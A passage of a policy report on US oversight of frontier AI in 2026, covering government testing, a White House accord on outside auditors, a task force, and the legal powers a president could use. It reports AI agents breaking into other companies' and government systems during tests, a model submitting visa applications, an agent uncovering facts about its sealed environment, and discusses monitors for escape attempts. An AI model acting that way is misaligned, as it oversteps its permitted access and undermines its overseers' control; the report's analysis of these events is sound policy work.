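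But CAISI kept the tasks of one software test secret without classifying the evaluation, and it published what the test measured and how each model scored. It also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The NSA has stronger reasons for secrecy, because some of its tasks may reveal its own methods or weaknesses in government systems. Those reasons apply less to the token limit, the number of attempts or a general description of the test.

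Outsiders cannot judge a result without such details. Readers of the Kimi K3 evaluation can see that the overall score rests on one benchmark and give it less weight. A utility that receives only the NSA's verdict cannot tell whether a model passed the threshold easily or barely, or whether the test included any defenders. Publication also exposes mistakes. Other evaluators learned from AISI's account of its July incident which of AISI's practices had become unsafe.

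Testers running a classified test have to keep secrets from the model too. In April 2026 AISI reported testing what an AI agent could learn about the sealed environment it was running in on the institute's research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI and one of the agent's operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Records of a classified test could therefore contain more than the questions and answers, and the NSA would have to check them before sharing them with a developer.

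### Staff and money

The German Marshall Fund estimates that CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time staff. Its British counterpart, AISI, already had more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024. CAISI has still completed more than 40 evaluations, and its joint work with AISI lets each institute use the other's tests and expertise.

CAISI does more than test models. In March, NIST (2026) listed AI adoption across the economy among CAISI's areas of work, and CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, evaluate AI products. Each new Chinese model adds to its testing work, and the NSA's classified reviews may draw on the same few experts.

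Computing costs look more manageable. At the price CAISI gives for text written by GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, ten attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost at most $4,500. The most capable models cost more, and week-long tasks could multiply the cost. But it is probably harder to pay for people who can design a realistic attack and read thousands of pages of a model's work, because AI developers and security companies want to hire them too.

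Evaluators also need money for security, especially when they hold models that lack safeguards. After the July incident, AISI began building tighter network controls and systems to monitor tests as they run. An agency that repeats AISI's cyber tests without similar protections could cause the kind of attack it is trying to prevent.

The NSA has more hacking expertise and far more experience with secret systems, but there are no public figures for the staff or money it has assigned to the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the resources for developing the benchmark were unclear. An agency can run an occasional review by borrowing staff from other work, but that becomes harder when several developers submit models in the same month. The order provides no extra money for this and no rule for which model should wait.

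## The September 2026 accord on outside auditors, and what followed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers during testing, and Anthropic also reported that its agents had broken into other companies' computers, according to the Reuters story *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026). In September, OpenAI said its models might also have targeted government websites. Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reported that the models had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

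The New York Times then reported on internal emails at OpenAI. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody acted on them. Executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Someone with access to the company's records might learn of such a dispute, but government testers who receive a nearly finished model a month before release would not.

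The incidents also carried legal risks. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action accused OpenAI of breaking a California computer-crime law at Hugging Face, and argued that the company was to blame even if its agents had acted on their own. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The midterm elections were six weeks away, and Republicans already faced local opposition to data centres. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

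### What the six companies signed

The next day Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, met technology executives over lunch at the White House. That evening Trump posted "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on his social network, Truth Social. Some accounts of the accord call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the title does not limit the accord to machines that surpass people.

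*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an AP report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023, did not sign.

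The companies agreed to take four steps:

1. Put "robust internal controls" in place. These must monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Review risks internally, and give the staff responsible enough authority to do it.
3. Work with an "independent external auditor".
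4. Set up a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

According to AP, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, but Reuters says the auditor assesses whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could check controls largely from company records, but would have to test the models to check whether they work as intended, which takes engineers and computing power. The companies may have had both tasks in mind, since Zuckerberg's explanation, reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), referred to both outside auditors and outside evaluators.

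The accord set no deadlines or auditing standard, and it did not require companies to publish the audits or show them to the government. It did not assign an agency to enforce the commitments or give anyone outside a company the power to stop a release after a bad audit. A company's board can already block a release, but the accord does not specify when it should.

The companies promised less about publication than in 2023, when they said they would publish their safety evaluations as far as they responsibly could. The accord's main additions are the auditor and the board committee. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what is in the accord. Some of the audit work may become public anyway, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model. It is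 unclear whether an auditor who examined only the company's controls would count as an outside evaluator under that law.

The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Some members of Congress already wanted compulsory review.

### How financial auditors compare

Companies whose shares trade on an American exchange already pay outside auditors, because they must publish yearly accounts that an independent accounting firm has checked. The firm depends on its client for income, and Congress has had to deal with the problems this has caused.

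In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following summer.

Under that Act, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts, hires the auditor and sets its pay. The auditor may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems. The Act also created a public board to inspect audit firms and write auditing standards. At larger companies the auditor gives an opinion on internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and must publish an adverse opinion if it finds a serious enough weakness. SEC rules require a company that dismisses its auditor to tell investors within four business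 days and to disclose recent disagreements with the auditor.

The accord borrows this system's general structure of controls, an auditor and a board committee, but leaves out the rules Congress added after Enron.

| | Financial audit of a listed company | Auditor under the accord | Government review under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Independent directors | The company | The government |
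| Who pays | The company | The company | The government |
| Standard | Published accounting and auditing rules | None named | Classified benchmark |
| Who supervises the evaluator | A public board and the SEC | Nobody named | Other parts of the government |
| Who sees the result | Investors and the public | The company's board committee | The government, and others as agencies see fit |
| What follows a bad result | Published adverse opinion, and possible action by the SEC | Whatever the company decides | Whatever the developer decides |

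Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of the model Tern, signs the accord. One of its controls is a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever Tern tries to leave its test environment. The auditor stages 20 attempts, and the monitor catches 17. With so few attempts, the monitor's long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. One auditor might conclude that the control works fairly well, and another that it is seriously deficient. Nobody could say which was right, because the accord does not define how many escapes are too many. After Larkfield's board committee reads the report, the company can fix the monitor, leave it alone, or quietly hire a more lenient auditor next year.

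Government testers could measure how well Tern hacks when told to, probably better than most private firms could. But they would receive the model without the company's internal records, so they might never find out about the faulty monitor. Ideally, a developer would have both an outside audit and government testing. Neither the accord nor the June order provides for the auditor and the government to share their findings.

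Unlike a federal agency, a private auditor does not answer to the President. Anthropic could reasonably prefer that kind of independence, because the Pentagon, under the same President, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use.

Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Accounting has professional examinations and a long history of shared practice, but few organisations know how to examine a frontier model. Some of those already test models for developers before launch. A developer that hired one of them as its auditor would recreate part of Andersen's problem. The auditor would be judging safeguards it had perhaps helped to improve, and it could lose the testing work as well as the audit if it wrote a harsh report.

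### Reactions to the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He expected companies to keep their promises because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and because they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Johnson described the accord more modestly as "a statement of principles" that sets expectations for the industry.

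The companies have a lot to lose, as the lawsuit against OpenAI shows, but they also did before the summer's break-ins. A company can't do much to police its competitors without seeing their audits, and the accord does not provide for sharing them. Competitors that go further and agree on common limits may also face antitrust claims.

Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", because they are so complex. This is an odd argument for an accord that depends on outside auditors. If he is right, an auditor will have to rely heavily on what the company's own engineers tell it.

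The signers differed in tone. Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, said that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, which may explain why the accord is so general.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was trying to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected hacking incidents to become more serious as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

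The libertarian Cato Institute was more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, wrote that self-regulation could be effective, but that safety and public trust would also require the government and others to take part.

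The administration wanted to keep that part small. At the day's events, Vice President Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

The administration also had political ties to the industry. Some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, in 2025 came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Reuters reports that Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. The donations give sceptics a reason to want an enforcer outside the White House, though they do not show that money shaped the accord.

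### The executive order of the same day

Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026 (reportedly Executive Order 14434). The fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) says the order's purpose is to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Reuters likewise reports that it instructs agencies to use "super intelligence" instead. The commitments on auditors are in the accord, an agreement between the President and the companies, and not in this order.

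A future president who dislikes the order has to revoke it, but can ignore the accord because it assigns no tasks to agencies and so leaves nothing to revoke.

An order on vocabulary cannot change a statute. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines "artificial intelligence", and agencies must still follow that definition when they apply laws that use it. The new term may cause some confusion, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Readers of federal documents will have to check whether the word means a future system of that kind or an ordinary chatbot. The new name of CAISI, the government's testing centre, already includes "Super Intelligence", although the centre tests models that exist today.

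### The Super Intelligence Force

At the White House on 29 September, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name an official to oversee the accord. Within a week he had announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He has three vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence
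- Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of the government's personnel office in 2025
- Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025

Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the task force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). These members all hold government posts, so the task force is not the independent board some people might have expected when Trump spoke of a committee to watch over the industry. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the task force was to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

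Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a regulator supervises auditors. At the SEC he could punish firms that broke the rules, but the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can advise the President and ask companies for information, but its members can compel a company to act only where their own agencies already have that power.

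Clayton's appointment also increased the influence of intelligence officials over frontier AI, because the NSA is one of the agencies whose work he coordinates.

The task force also had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Similar divisions had complicated the drafting of the June order.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which it must work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three kinds of risk:

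- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be either helpful or harmful
- "model control and accountability"

This list is wider than the June order's threshold, which covers only hacking. Control of models was also the main problem in the summer's incidents. David Sacks, who co-chaired the council in the spring, opposed government approval of models before release, so the council's report may be cautious about recommending it.

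The task force divided the rest of its work among its members. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The system would partly fill the gap that the June order's framework left on incidents before release, although the public might not see the companies' reports.

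A new incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, showed why officials wanted such warnings and became the first case for the task force. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

They set out no consequences for a company that ignored them. The June export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that the government could find a way to act, but companies had no published rule on how quickly they must report an incident or how serious an incident had to be to require a report. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

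### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord's first dates were set on 3 December, when task force leaders met representatives of the six companies. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, also attended. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments that the White House published that evening.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What remains open |
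|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the six companies' standards will be similar |
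| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether anyone outside the company will see its conclusions |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but still called the accord nonbinding. That seems fair, because before the meeting a company could keep saying indefinitely that it was working on the accord. From January, journalists and members of Congress can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired, and any that can't name one will have missed a deadline it accepted.

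In the White House's wording, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This sounds broader than checking whether controls work, and "monitor" suggests ongoing work rather than a single inspection. But the White House did not say whether auditors would test unreleased models, or whether a company had to give them a version without safeguards.

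The controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, which responds directly to the break-ins. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the critical areas. Unauthorised access to other computers clearly counts. The year-end commitments also include plans for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, according to Faisal, so a company's auditor may have to deal with much more than escapes from test environments.

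Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, a group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. A single channel could help companies adopt similar standards, and would save officials from negotiating with each company separately. But an industry body will be passing on information about problems that its members might prefer to describe in their own way. A direct report to the government would also be quicker for an urgent incident.

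Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor hired in December could help write the standards, which would make good use of its expertise but would leave it judging its own work. If it waits until the standards are ready, it could have little or no time to examine the controls before the board committee meets, because the standards and the meeting are both due by 31 January. The first compliance reviews may therefore have to rely mainly on what the companies' internal teams report.

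The task force's 120 days end less than two weeks later. By then its leaders should know whether the companies have hired auditors and the boards have met, but they may not have any completed audits to help them judge whether voluntary commitments are enough.

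## What a president can require without Congress

The June 2026 order and the September accord both depend on companies' consent. No statute written for frontier models lets a president force a developer to report test results, submit a model for testing or withhold one from release, so government lawyers have turned to older laws on defence production, foreign emergencies, exports and purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* surveys these laws and concludes that they might achieve some of the goals of a licensing system, but that a robust one would almost certainly need new legislation.

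### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The 2023 reporting duty rested on section 705 of *The Defense Production Act* (U.S. Congress, 1950). It lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect records, premises and property. Each demand must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act. The section specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

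The case for applying the Defense Production Act to AI developers starts with its broad wording, which covers more than arms makers and physical goods. The Act also counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, so a model that can attack a power grid is relevant even if the armed forces never use it.

The main objection is that Congress wrote the section to help the government manage defence production, but the 2023 order used it to monitor a commercial technology. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, stressed that Biden had based a testing and reporting requirement on a "Cold War–era law". In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute argues more generally that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into an all-purpose economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defence.

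A typical survey under the Act ends once the answers are in, unlike the 2023 reporting duty. In November 2026, according to a Newsroom America listing, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced such a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry. The rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required AI developers to report every quarter for as long as they trained large models.

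The complaint about continuing reports is the weaker part of the objection, because section 705 mentions reports and record-keeping and does not limit how often the President may ask. The complaint about purpose is stronger, but it would probably only narrow the questions, since results on hacking or biological weapons have an obvious link to defence even if results on biased hiring advice do not. Before starting an inquiry, officials must also define its purpose and make sure that no agency already has adequate data. A developer whose model CAISI had just tested could use the second condition to resist.

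The power is also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Act, including section 705. Trump invoked the Act again on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). This suggests that Congress extended the Act.

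### Compulsory orders under the same Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to accept a defence contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. In February 2026 defence officials threatened to use the Act to get unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Some experts called the threat unprecedented. The Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court had to rule on the threat.

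An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to deny that the Act covers AI at all. But Biden used only the power to gather information, and each demand under Title I needs its own justification. An order for a service the developer already sells is fairly ordinary, but an order for a product that does not exist, such as a version of an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, is much harder to justify.

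Title I also lets the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. This provision deals with shortages, so it does not suit a government that wants to ban a model because too many people could use it.

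### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate many dealings with foreigners. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from abroad, and a foreign country or its nationals must have an interest in the property involved. The 2023 order relied on this Act for its planned rule on foreign customers of cloud companies. That rule fits the Act's conditions well, but an American developer's release of a model to American users does not.

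The Act also forbids the President to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under the Act. A chatbot's answers might fall under the same exception, although a court could treat working attack code differently from an essay.

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act's power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) reports that the government had by then collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs.

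The ruling undermines a ban on foreign access less than it undermines a tariff, because the Act expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But it shows that the Court does not read general words as granting an additional power just because the President has declared an emergency. A Lawfare article on compulsory vetting of AI models fairly quickly dismissed both the emergency Act and the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the President wartime control over communications facilities.

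### Export controls and the suspension of Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The directive was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

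According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation, section 744.22(b), aimed at exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

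For those provisions to support the directive, Commerce would have to win three arguments:

1. **The model is a controlled technology.** The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any such item, and that Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code, but never the model itself, as something it could control.
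2. **Letting someone use the model exports it.** In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's own Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.
3. **The danger justifies a worldwide rule.** The military intelligence regulation covers a defined set of countries, but the letter also shut out users in Canada and Britain.

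The second argument matters most, because ordinary customers never receive Anthropic's weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this risk to reverse engineering. People can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs. If the risk of reverse engineering does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

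Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". An answer containing attack code might itself be information needed to develop or use hacking tools that the rules already control. Cutting off all foreign users could then be a reasonable precaution if Anthropic's filters did not work. David Sacks, who defended the directive, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor.

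The directive's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for customers who only typed questions. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Commerce may have been responding to a real danger, but the text of the law gives little support for a worldwide ban on use.

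No known ruling settles the point. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The suit faced another obstacle because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

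Commerce could write a sounder rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a category reserved for newly controlled items. All developers could then see the same threshold, and a court would have something more definite to review than a letter to one company. Commerce would still need to explain in the rule why using a model counts as exporting it.

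### Conditions on government purchases

Federal procurement law lets the President set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. Requiring sellers to provide test results fits this purpose, since a buyer has good reason to ask whether a product is safe. An agency could also refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested.

In *Allbaugh*, the case about union agreements on construction projects, the court indicated that the president's power to set conditions on federal purchases weakens as the conditions move away from the purchase itself. A condition on models the government is not buying would be one example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated. Three federal appeals courts kept that requirement blocked, while a fourth accepted it.

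Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon exposed a second limit. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled on the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, stop all agencies from using its products and ban defence contractors from doing any business with it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the official record supporting these actions "slim". Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position in contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

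Courts still give the military a lot of freedom in choosing suppliers. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to pause a related designation, made under a different rule, because it did not want to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). That case was still pending in late August (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The two decisions suggest that an agency can turn down a model for almost any reason related to its needs, but cannot use its purchasing power to punish a company for its opinions.

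### Youngstown and the major questions doctrine

Courts judge presidential power mostly by a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had found it too slow and cumbersome to use.

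Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and described three situations:

- A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power.
- Where Congress has been silent, the President and Congress may share authority, and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.
- A president who acts against Congress's will has the least power, and wins only if the Constitution gives that power to the President alone.

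Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had set up other ways to handle labor disputes and had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants. An AI reporting duty under section 705 would belong in the first group if the section covers it, while a ban on model releases would belong in the second or third. Congress has considered bills on testing without passing one, but that is weak evidence that it opposes testing, since most bills fail, and for many reasons.

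Even if a president relies on a statute, the major questions doctrine may apply. It requires the government to show clear authorisation from Congress before claiming a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to Biden's student debt relief in 2023.

The doctrine's future became less certain after the tariff case. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it (Venable, 2026). The other three justices in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Roberts wrote that the doctrine has "no exception" for emergency statutes and still applies when foreign affairs are involved (Reason, 2026), but no majority joined those passages. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had argued in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

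The six justices disagreed about method, but all of them rejected a sweeping power based on a few general words. A president who argued that typing a question to a chatbot is an "export" could lose under either method.

### Free speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. Courts accept many mandatory factual reports, such as company accounts and tax returns, but are more suspicious when the government makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against a California law that made online companies assess how their services might harm children. The court treated the assessments as compelled opinions, even though companies had to give them only to state officials.

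A duty to report that a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks would probably survive that reasoning. A duty to explain how the model might harm society is less likely to. Courts are still deciding how to treat AI disclosure laws. A judge refused to block a California law that makes developers disclose what went into their training data, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

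Blocking a release raises the more serious problem of prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech, although they allow more regulation of what the code does when it runs. A developer that wanted to publish its weights for anyone to study would have the strongest speech claim, while a company selling access to a hacking tool would have a weaker one. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but Congress had passed that law after years of debate.

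Trade secrets complicate testing more than reporting. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. The Court also held that a company has no such claim if it submits data knowing the terms and receives a benefit in return, such as permission to sell a pesticide. A similar exchange for AI would require a statute that offers permission to sell models. Section 705 instead offers confidentiality, and another federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets. These protections work reasonably well for a report, but a stolen copy of a model's weights could cost its developer so much that the threat of a fine would not be adequate protection.

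### Three possible orders

The table matches each power with three orders a president might sign.

| Power | Report test results | Hand over a model before release | Ban a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Good fit | Arguable, through the power to inspect property | No |
| Title I of the Defense Production Act | No | Arguable, if the developer already sells such access | Only if the model is scarce and critical |
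| Emergency economic powers | For dealings with foreigners | Weak | For dealings with foreigners |
| Export controls | With a licence application | As a condition of a licence | For foreign users, if access is an export |
| Government purchasing | For models agencies buy | For models agencies buy | No, but agencies can refuse to buy |

The reporting duty is the most likely to survive a legal challenge. Section 705 mentions reports, protects the information companies submit, and would not have to be read much more broadly to cover the duty. The burden would also be small and fall on a few large companies, which makes it hard to present the duty as a major question. No developer is known to have challenged the survey that Commerce sent out in January 2024. The duty would be more vulnerable if it forced companies to run tests they would not otherwise run, because a power to obtain information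 does not clearly include a power to make someone create it.

A court could uphold or strike down a duty to hand over a model. The government's best argument is that section 705 allows inspection of "property" as well as records, and that running a benchmark on a model counts as inspecting it. A developer would answer that Congress had warehouses and ledgers in mind, and that spending weeks attacking a model goes well beyond inspection. The Fourth Amendment also generally entitles a business to ask a neutral decision-maker to review an inspection demand before the business can be punished for refusing.

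Whether an order survived in court would depend largely on how it was written. An order would have a fair chance if it had government testers use a model on the developer's own computers and look only for abilities that threaten military systems or critical infrastructure. An order to deliver the weights of every new model to the NSA would probably fail, because section 705 does not mention surrendering property and the government might owe compensation.

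A ban on release is the requirement least likely to survive a court challenge. None of the five powers clearly covers an American developer that offers a model to Americans, and the Supreme Court has demanded clear authority for measures like a permanent ban on a product worth billions of dollars. A judge might allow a ban of a few days while a model was attacking hospitals, but would expect the government to show its evidence.

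A government can sometimes get its way with weak legal authority. Anthropic complied with the June directive, and its models returned before any court had ruled on it. A developer that sues must keep working with the agencies it is suing, and it may lose more from a month's delay than from accepting their terms. A doubtful power can therefore be effective for short interventions, but it is a much weaker basis for a permanent system.

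### Why the June order disclaims preclearance

Section 3(c) of the June 2026 order states that nothing in section 3 authorises licensing or preclearance. This partly reflects policy, as the administration refuses in the order's opening "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register). The clause also avoids a legal fight. The order relies only on the general authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", which is enough for the President to tell officials to design a voluntary scheme. Compulsory approval would have needed a specific statute, and a developer could have immediately challenged a requirement imposed without one.

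After Commerce used its separate export powers against Anthropic, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described the scheme as a voluntary framework "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". Courts sometimes examine whether compliance described as voluntary was coerced. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten regulatory action to make private companies suppress someone else's speech. A developer could try to apply that reasoning to a release it delayed under threat, but it would have to show that the threat was real and persuade a court that releasing the model was speech. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request but has not made this argument.

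### Whether an order can displace state AI laws

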